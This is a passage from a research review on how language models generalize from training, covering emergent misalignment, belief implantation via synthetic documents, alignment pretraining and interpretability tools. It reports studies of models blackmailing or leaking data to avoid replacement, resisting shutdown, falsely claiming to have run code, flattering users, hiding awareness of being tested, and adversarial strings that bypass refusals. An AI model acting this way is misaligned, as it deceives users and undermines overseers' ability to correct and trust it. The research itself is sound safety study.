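$$\Delta W\,x = \eta\,(\mu\cdot x)\,\delta$$

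Suppose every prompt's activity has a shared component of length 8 and a component of length 6 for its own topic, with all these components at right angles to one another. Then $\mu\cdot\mu = 100$ and $\mu\cdot x = 64$, so training on code affects a question about another topic 64% as much as it affects a question about code.

The same example illustrates another rival explanation, that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues defend this view in their 2026 paper "Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard". To change only its answers about code, the layer in the example has to respond only to the topic and not to the shared component. That requires a weight change $10/6$, or about 1.7, times as large as the smallest one that changes the answers about code and lets the effect spread.

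*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, cites another explanation, from Minegishi and colleagues, based on the geometry of features. Features in superposition overlap, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If the features for bad advice and for malice have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding one unit of the first adds 0.3 units of the second. Zhang's group did not test this explanation directly. They did find, partly in agreement with Li's results, that a question's activations before fine-tuning predicted 22 to 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterwards.

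These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The calculation predicts how strongly a change $\delta$ will spread to other prompts, but it doesn't explain why $\delta$ makes the model threaten people rather than just write worse code. Persona features offer an explanation for that. Features for villains and for bad advice may lie close together because the two occurred together in pretraining text.

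Li and colleagues offer two arguments against personas in particular. One is that different training data can produce different directions associated with misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, though *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this left open whether the models also share components. Li's group found that the similarity did not extend to insecure code. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

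This is good evidence against a single direction for misalignment, but weaker evidence against shared persona features, because an average difference in activity mixes many features, including ones for code. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature was active after training on either kind of data, even though the insecure-code model's behaviour was the most distinctive.

Their other argument is based on comparing fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. In the four models they tested, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with an evil system prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply activate a general evil persona. However, the correlations with the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt, almost the same as the −0.65 after fine-tuning.

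The main correlation also overstates how predictable single answers are. Li's group averaged results over sets of up to 20 questions at similar distances and correlated those averages, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer with the best result. In the three advice datasets, nearby questions tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer regardless of distance. The insecure-code data did not have this problem.

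### How much the rates depend on the test

Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added a random token to the end of test questions and scored the average harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. Between the versions of a question with the least and most harmful answers, the gap averaged 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. A rate measured on eight fixed questions, as in much of the early work, may therefore partly reflect their exact wording.

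The form of the training data also matters. Li's group rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. A persona explanation based only on what the answers reveal about their author would not predict such a large difference, unless the model treats code as weaker evidence of character.

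Dubiński and colleagues found that results on individual questions could differ from the average. When they asked GPT-4o what it would wish for, using the Python cue, models fine-tuned on some mixtures with less insecure code gave more misaligned answers than models fine-tuned on mixtures with more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also criticises relying on a single misalignment rate, because the rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and a loss of ability can be counted as malice. It measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

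Evidence on how easily the change can be undone is also mixed. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by using about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found similarly quick recovery, but attributed most of it to differences in response length between the two datasets. With lengths matched, its models could switch repeatedly between misalignment and alignment. It concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, and finds little evidence of a stable internal sign of it. That conflicts with the toxic persona feature's perfect record in GPT-4o, though the feature was tested only on OpenAI's models and datasets.

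### Predicting side effects in advance

A theory of generalization should predict side effects before training, but until recently researchers had only a few dozen examples to test such a theory on. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking requests and answers that make a small model show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, although other models given the data would not predict it. They found 6,575 such datasets, and many had the same effect on larger models and other model families.

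Ye and colleagues cite a side effect of this kind in a released model. Anthropic discovered only after deploying Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for teaching business skills had made it less honest.

In trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time. The data therefore often contain the information needed to predict the behaviour, even when experts do not see it. Persona selection, distance from the training data and feature geometry each imply a way to make this prediction. Ye and colleagues have not compared these theories, but their collection of datasets is large enough to test which one predicts side effects in advance.

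## Experiments that teach by description instead of demonstration

In the fine-tuning experiments so far, the training data contained examples of the behaviour researchers wanted a model to learn. Researchers can also train a model on text that only describes a behaviour and then check whether the model adopts it. If it does, the model must already link the words for the behaviour to the ability to carry it out.

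### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, then asked it questions such as "What's the weather like today?" and told it to reply as Pangolin. The fine-tuning data included no German answers and the prompt did not mention German, so the model had to rely on the description to know which language to use. They call this out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that the prompt does not repeat, without writing out intermediate steps.

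Berglund and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot. It then did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attribute to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases of each sentence instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They leave open why paraphrases help. One likely reason is that a model can learn a repeated sentence as a fixed string of words, whereas varied wordings favour storing what they have in common. Word order may also matter. The researchers noticed that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville" could not supply the name when the sentence began with the office.

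Accuracy increased with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them. Part of this trend arose because small models were worse at the tasks even when the description was in the prompt. The task was harder when the model had to combine two facts, such as that a company called Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, and the best average score fell to 9%.

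A description can also affect what reinforcement learning finds. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10\cdot \text{German}(y)$$

The first term ranges from 0 to 1, and $\text{German}(y)$ is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. A model fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. A control model whose fine-tuning data omitted Pangolin never found the larger reward. The descriptions had made the first model likely enough to write in German during RL that it could earn the reward. RL also made the model tend to answer in German when it played other chatbots.

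Out-of-context reasoning can also lead to false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the models associate concepts that occur together in training, whether or not one causes the other. If every Parisian in the training data happened to keep bees, a model might infer that a new Parisian keeps bees as readily as it infers that they speak French.

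### Stating a rule learned from examples

The reverse test is whether a model can describe something it has only seen in examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would reveal the coded city. When asked which city a code stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also distinguish the city's typical food from those of neighbouring countries, giving the right answer an average probability of 57%.

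In another task, the model saw single flips of a biased coin. Some copies of the model learned from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and others from one that does so 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart takes many flips. After 122 flips, the standard error of the observed share of heads is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{122}} \approx 0.04$$

The halfway point between the two coins' biases is 0.05, or about 1.3 standard errors, from either one, so an observer who chooses the coin whose bias is closer to the observed frequency will be right about 90% of the time. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave to a bias of 0.8 correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5. The models must therefore have combined information from many examples during training.

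The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could write Python definitions for most of the simple functions it had learned from input-output pairs, including $x + 883$, but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, it learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was only better than chance, and still poor, at identifying the pair. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. As with the chatbots, fine-tuning attached a new name to something the models already knew, such as Paris or division by three.

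Some models can also describe their own learned tendencies. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, and in some circumstances the models then described themselves as risk-taking. This could happen without self-examination if fine-tuning strengthened a representation of risk that affects both choices and wording. The model would then pick risky options and become more likely to write "risky" about itself.

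*Looking Inward* (2024) offers some evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions changed when their behaviour did. However, these models were explicitly trained to make such predictions, while Betley's were not.

Self-descriptions can in turn pass on the tendency. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4.1 model became misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes and then made statements about itself. Fine-tuning the original GPT-4.1 on these statements made it misaligned slightly more often than the model that had written them, while statements from an ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The meaning of the statements may not be the only cause, because a model's writing can pass traits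 to a copy of the same model even when people can't see any sign of those traits in it.

### How researchers implant a belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses descriptions on a much larger scale. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then specific ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. They put a marker before each synthetic document and excluded the marker from the loss. Without the marker and the web pages, the model brought up the claim in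 unrelated conversations.

They then tested how far the model treated the claim like something it had learned in pretraining. In tests of generality, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget from prompts that didn't mention the claim. In tests of robustness, it had to answer from first principles after being warned that its training was false, or defend its answer over four turns against another model. Finally, they used probes to test whether it represented the claim the way it represents true statements.

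For most claims, the model used the false information in all these tasks and held to it under pressure. The original model also used the claims when given a persuasive system prompt, but it often abandoned them when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable even after training on documents. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text.

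After either prompting or document training, an ordinary truth probe usually classified the new claim as true and the old one as false, so passing this probe does not show that a belief will survive an argument. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe to find any direction that separated false statements from true ones in general. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of five about plausible earlier events. Detection does not prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that.

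A November follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to get similar results without training a new model for every claim. It fine-tuned one model on documents about many facts, with each document's fact stated in the system prompt, so that the model would learn to adopt whatever facts a prompt contained. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the fine-tuned model abandoned its beliefs under repeated push-back more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

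### Describing AI systems during pretraining

If documents can change what a model believes about ovens, they might also change how it expects AI assistants to behave, and so how it behaves as one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. For another model, the researchers removed most text about AI.

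Each test question offered an AI assistant a good and a bad course of action. One set of questions came from articles and a second set from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
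| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50%. The 51% is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AIs create a bad disposition, especially as those stories had no effect on the textbook questions. The drop to 9% and 6% is much stronger evidence that positive descriptions shape behaviour. But a typical document described an AI weighing both actions and choosing the good one, which is close to a third-person demonstration.

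Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on positive documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on negative documents no longer behaved worse than the one trained on ordinary text, and in fact behaved better. Adding positive documents only at the end of base-model training took about a tenth as much synthetic text and, after post-training, worked nearly as well (15.2% bad choices) as adding them throughout (13.2%). The positive documents lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

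In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of Tice's documents, followed by SFT and RL on reasoning tasks. On Tice's questions, the positive and negative documents still had opposite effects, though smaller ones. On more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document generally behaved at least as well as one trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, average scores were about the same for all three. The documents may therefore have made good conduct more salient to the model without determining whether it would behave well.

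### Descriptions that decide what examples mean

Descriptions may work best when demonstrations follow. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. For the first copy, the reason was that the preferred cheeses were affordable, and for the second, that they were American. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions.

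They also tested models as company email agents that learn they will be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. Training on documents about a set of principles, then fine-tuning on good answers in ordinary conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Either step alone left the rates much higher, except that Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents after enough fine-tuning on answers that included written reasoning.

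Anthropic used a similar approach on Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes its intended character, and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later RL. Models learned the facts less well when the researchers rewrote the documents as conversations in which Claude answered questions about itself. They suggest that a model learns facts about the world from documents, whereas invented facts in an assistant's answers may also teach it that the assistant makes things up.

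Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show that a few later examples can override what a model learned from a description. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When tested on cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning assignments (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

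This result is less surprising than it looks from the 2% share. The charter and the profit motive predicted all the other examples equally well, so only the 164 conflicting ones were evidence about which to follow. If each of those were just 1.05 times as likely under the profit motive as under the charter, an ideal observer who saw them all would multiply the odds in favour of the profit motive by $1.05^{164}$, or about 3,000. The persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about a character, would predict a shift of this kind.

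The model still recited and endorsed the charter after its behaviour had changed. A related model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The description had therefore given the model usable information about the rules but no lasting tendency to follow them.

The models also had difficulty learning rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues omitted two of the charter's seven clauses from those examples. Training on documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only general descriptions. This test is harder than Pangolin because the models could already answer in German, whereas they had to assemble the charter's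 rules from more familiar parts.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and language models have different concepts and need new words, or neologisms, to communicate about them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on the assistant Gemma 3 4B. They added one word to its vocabulary and put it into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer", followed by answers with some property, such as flattery. They then adjusted only the vector $e$ that represents the new word at the model's input, leaving all the other parameters $\theta$ unchanged:

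$$\min_{e}\ \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} L_\theta\big(x(e),\,y_c,\,y_r\big)$$

Here $x(e)$ is the request containing the new word, $y_c$ is an answer with the property and $y_r$ is one of the model's usual answers. The loss is a variant of DPO that also rewards raising the probability of $y_c$ itself.

The model learned the new word from demonstrations, but afterwards it could often describe the word in English. Hewitt's group checked a description by putting it in the request in place of the new word. In an informal trial, they asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also greatly shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model.

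The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each method reproduced. Gemini wrote the longer descriptions by summarizing Gemma's replies to a questionnaire about the word.

| Property of the answers | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
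| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can pass this test without capturing what the word means. Following the description for wrong answers means writing random strings, misspellings and single words picked from a list. This will certainly produce wrong answers, but it is not the same as giving an incorrect answer on purpose.

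A model can learn a new word from definitions, without demonstrations. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained a new word's vector only on texts that define a concept, again with the rest of the model frozen. When the concept was hallucination, the model hallucinated more when asked for it and less when asked to avoid it. Recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form, showed the same pattern.

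Because the network does not change in these experiments, a new word can only elicit behaviour that the network could already produce. This supports the view that the word names something that already existed in the network, though the network may not have had a single concept for it. One of Hewitt's words stood for answers to which a Gemini model gives a higher probability, a property with no ordinary English name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt. The word's vector may represent an existing concept that people lack, or a useful combination of several concepts. Comparing the sparse-autoencoder features that the new word activates with those that its English descriptions activate could help distinguish these possibilities.

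A new word can also get its effect from changes elsewhere in the network. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the English instruction in inoculation prompting with a new token. In the original models, an English label for reckless advice multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by at least 50. The trained token multiplied them by 2 to 5 in Qwen and had no effect in Gemma. The token had hardly any of the label's meaning for the original models, and the paper attributes its protective effect to the fine-tuned model's activations. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) instead teaches a new token's meaning through synthetic documents. Its instructions forbid the document writer to use the ordinary word "quarantine", from which the token takes its name, so the model has to learn the meaning from the surrounding descriptions.

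## Evidence from assistants in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained or altered a model to study a particular question. Assistants in public use offer more realistic evidence because they have been through full commercial training and answer requests that no researcher would have thought to write. They also produce enough text to reveal rare behaviour. If an assistant does something in one response out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of detecting it, while a service that produces ten million responses a day will generate about a hundred examples daily.

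Outsiders rarely know what data went into a commercial model, and there is usually no copy of the model trained the same way but without the suspected cause. A behavior that seems to come from pretraining could instead come from a few thousand examples in post-training.

### Assistants that write as if they were human

When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues count such answers as evidence for the persona selection model, in which the Assistant is a character that draws on the people and fictional figures in pretraining text. They also cite Chowdhury and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro it did not have, and described mistakes such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a new line of the screen. A Claude model running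 a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Phrases such as "our ancestors" are weak evidence by themselves, since the people who write example answers for SFT might use them too. Behaviour that post-training would not be expected to produce is stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes produced panicked text while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse at those times. Training that rewards success should discourage this, so it more likely came from human writing. The case of o3 is less clear, because reward training may have encouraged it to claim that it had checked its work, although the details of the laptop probably come from what programmers write about their own laptops.

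Some of the characters that models inherit from their training text are machines. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would favour this goal. Because the opening words already presupposed a secret goal, the result shows what the network associates with a scheming AI, but not that Claude had such a goal in ordinary use.

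### Answers that fit no character

Other behaviour resembles no person or fictional character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its written reasoning but then answered "No" and called the sum incorrect, before apologizing and calling it true. People posting online seldom reverse themselves so quickly about a basic sum. Marks and colleagues attribute the model's behaviour to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Arcuschin and colleagues have documented similar reversals in several assistants.

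In reply, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is simulating a character but doing it badly. They compare it to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. The line would stop being an attempt to write the character only if the number had some other purpose, such as a coded message to readers. For 3 + 5, they think the network may have learned two conflicting traits, a habit of treating simple questions as tricks and a wide knowledge of arithmetic.

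They explain adversarial strings in a similar way. Zou and colleagues used an optimization procedure to find meaningless strings of text that make open models comply with harmful requests. The procedure searches for strings that make the response begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". Gibberish would not persuade any plausible character to comply, but a character who has begun to comply will probably continue.

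These replies are reasonable, but a theory that can attribute any odd answer to a faulty simulation is hard to refute. Putting the same sum to characters in a story or a forum thread would help. A bias towards "No" would look like a learned trait of the Assistant if it appeared only in that character's answers, and more like a fault in how the network handles such questions if it appeared for every speaker. Either way, the model's reasoning contained the right answer, but the first word of its reply did not depend on it. The base models that encoded negated statements correctly and then misjudged them had a similar problem.

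### Instructions to think about something

Assistants often describe their own thoughts, but a model could learn to do this from the many human descriptions of thinking in pretraining text, without any access to its internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) compared what Claude models report with what researchers can measure or change inside them.

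In one experiment, Lindsey asked a model to write a particular sentence and told it either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Lindsey then measured how closely the model's activity on the sentence's tokens matched a vector for that word. In certain layers, the match was above the baseline under both instructions, but stronger when the model was told to think about the word. All nine production models in the study showed this pattern. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to directly telling the model to do so.

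Other experiments tested whether models can detect a change in their own activity. Lindsey told the model that a thought might have been injected, added the vector for a concept to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the layer and strength were right. In the successful cases, the model reported an injected thought before the vector had affected the text, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. In another test, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply, and Claude later called it an accident. Claude accepted the word as intended when Lindsey also added a vector for bread to the activity before that word.

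The study includes a control that is rare in research on commercial models, because Anthropic had unreleased variants built from the same pretrained models but post-trained to avoid refusals. Some older production models tended to refuse the introspection exercises, and their variants did better. Post-training therefore affected how readily these models reported on themselves.

Lindsey stresses that most trials failed and that injecting vectors puts a model in an unnatural situation. Even in successful trials, the experiment can confirm only that the model detected something and named it correctly. When Claude described an injected vector for capital letters as "overly intense", it may have made up the description.

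### Which concepts a model can report and use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to list the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They estimated how a small change in the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ affects the last layer at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

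$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output matrix gives one vector $v_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The product $v_w\cdot h$ indicates how strongly the activity $h$ disposes the model to write $w$, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space consists of the activity patterns that combine a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

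For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this concept, the group measured the activity's coordinates $c$ along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and exchanged them:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_{\text{spider}}\;\; v_{\text{ant}}\,]$$

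Here $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates and leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. The swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

The group also computed a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activity on prompts about it. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In one task, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated middle step. The table shows how often a swap put the new item among the five most likely outputs in the naming task, or made the new answer the most likely output in the question task.

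| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Questions with a middle step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part of the concept vectors inside the J-space typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of their variance in the naming task and about 10 to 15% in the question task. Most of what a model encodes about a concept therefore seems to have little effect on its reports except through this small part.

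Some of the difference comes from the method. J-lens vectors are averages of gradients, so a push along them should change the output more than an equal push in most other directions. The better evidence is that the same swap affects some tasks and not others. In the background section's experiment on Spanish passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed only the explicit answers, and the model still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

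A similar test used passages with lines of about equal length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the vectors that represent numbers had no effect. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. Replacing the vectors for the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to 65. The model used information about length in both cases, but in different ways. An assistant's statements about a concept may therefore reveal little about how it uses the same information when writing.

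The lens also clarifies Lindsey's result about aquariums. With no instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens while the model copied an unrelated text. When the model was told to ignore the concept, it appeared on some trials, though far less often than when the model was told to focus on it. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore". In some cases, mentioning the concept raised its activity almost as much as an instruction to focus on it. Much of what looks like obedience may therefore be a response to the word itself.

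Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space of an assistant with that of its base model to see what post-training changes. After post-training, words for the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. "Damn" appeared when the model was told to suppress a thought and failed. These are ordinary English words, so post-training seems to make old concepts active in new places. But the lens can only show concepts that have a token in the vocabulary, so it would miss a new concept without one.

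The group also used the J-space to change behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but did not train the ethical behaviour itself. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This is unusually direct evidence of how training can turn a concept into a disposition, because the researchers both produced the change and largely reversed it.

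The lens is still imprecise. It gives mostly meaningless words in the first third of the layers. When the group applied single swaps to 16 different kinds of question, only 76 of 192 gave the expected answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute such noisy gradients that they corrupt the average. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of similar activations and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It detected intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

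### Tracing a habit to a reward

Developers can search their own training data and rewards for the cause of a trait. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flattering and too ready to agree. In its second explanation, which Willison (2025) discusses, OpenAI said that its RL combines rewards from several sources and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

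Suppose, for example, that the total reward is $r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$. An accurate answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The flattering answer has the higher total once $w$ exceeds 0.5. A developer could therefore make a model more sycophantic by changing a weight, without adding any examples of flattery.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a stranger habit in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. The word was especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt described as playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate under other settings:

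$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs that mentioned them. During training, mentions also rose without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it. The reward applied only under that prompt, so the habit must have spread to outputs produced without it. OpenAI adds that developers reuse model outputs as SFT data, which can reinforce a habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

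Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this shows only that fewer people were using the prompt that elicited them. GPT-5.5 provides stronger evidence. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. The evidence that the reward caused these mentions is strong, although OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the reward, which would be the decisive test. The model presumably learned what goblins are in pretraining, and the reward changed how often it mentioned them.

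### How far developers trust these tools

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model registered that it was being tested but did not write this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible description can still contain errors. The researchers therefore checked their main cases with independent methods.

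Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what a model does. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

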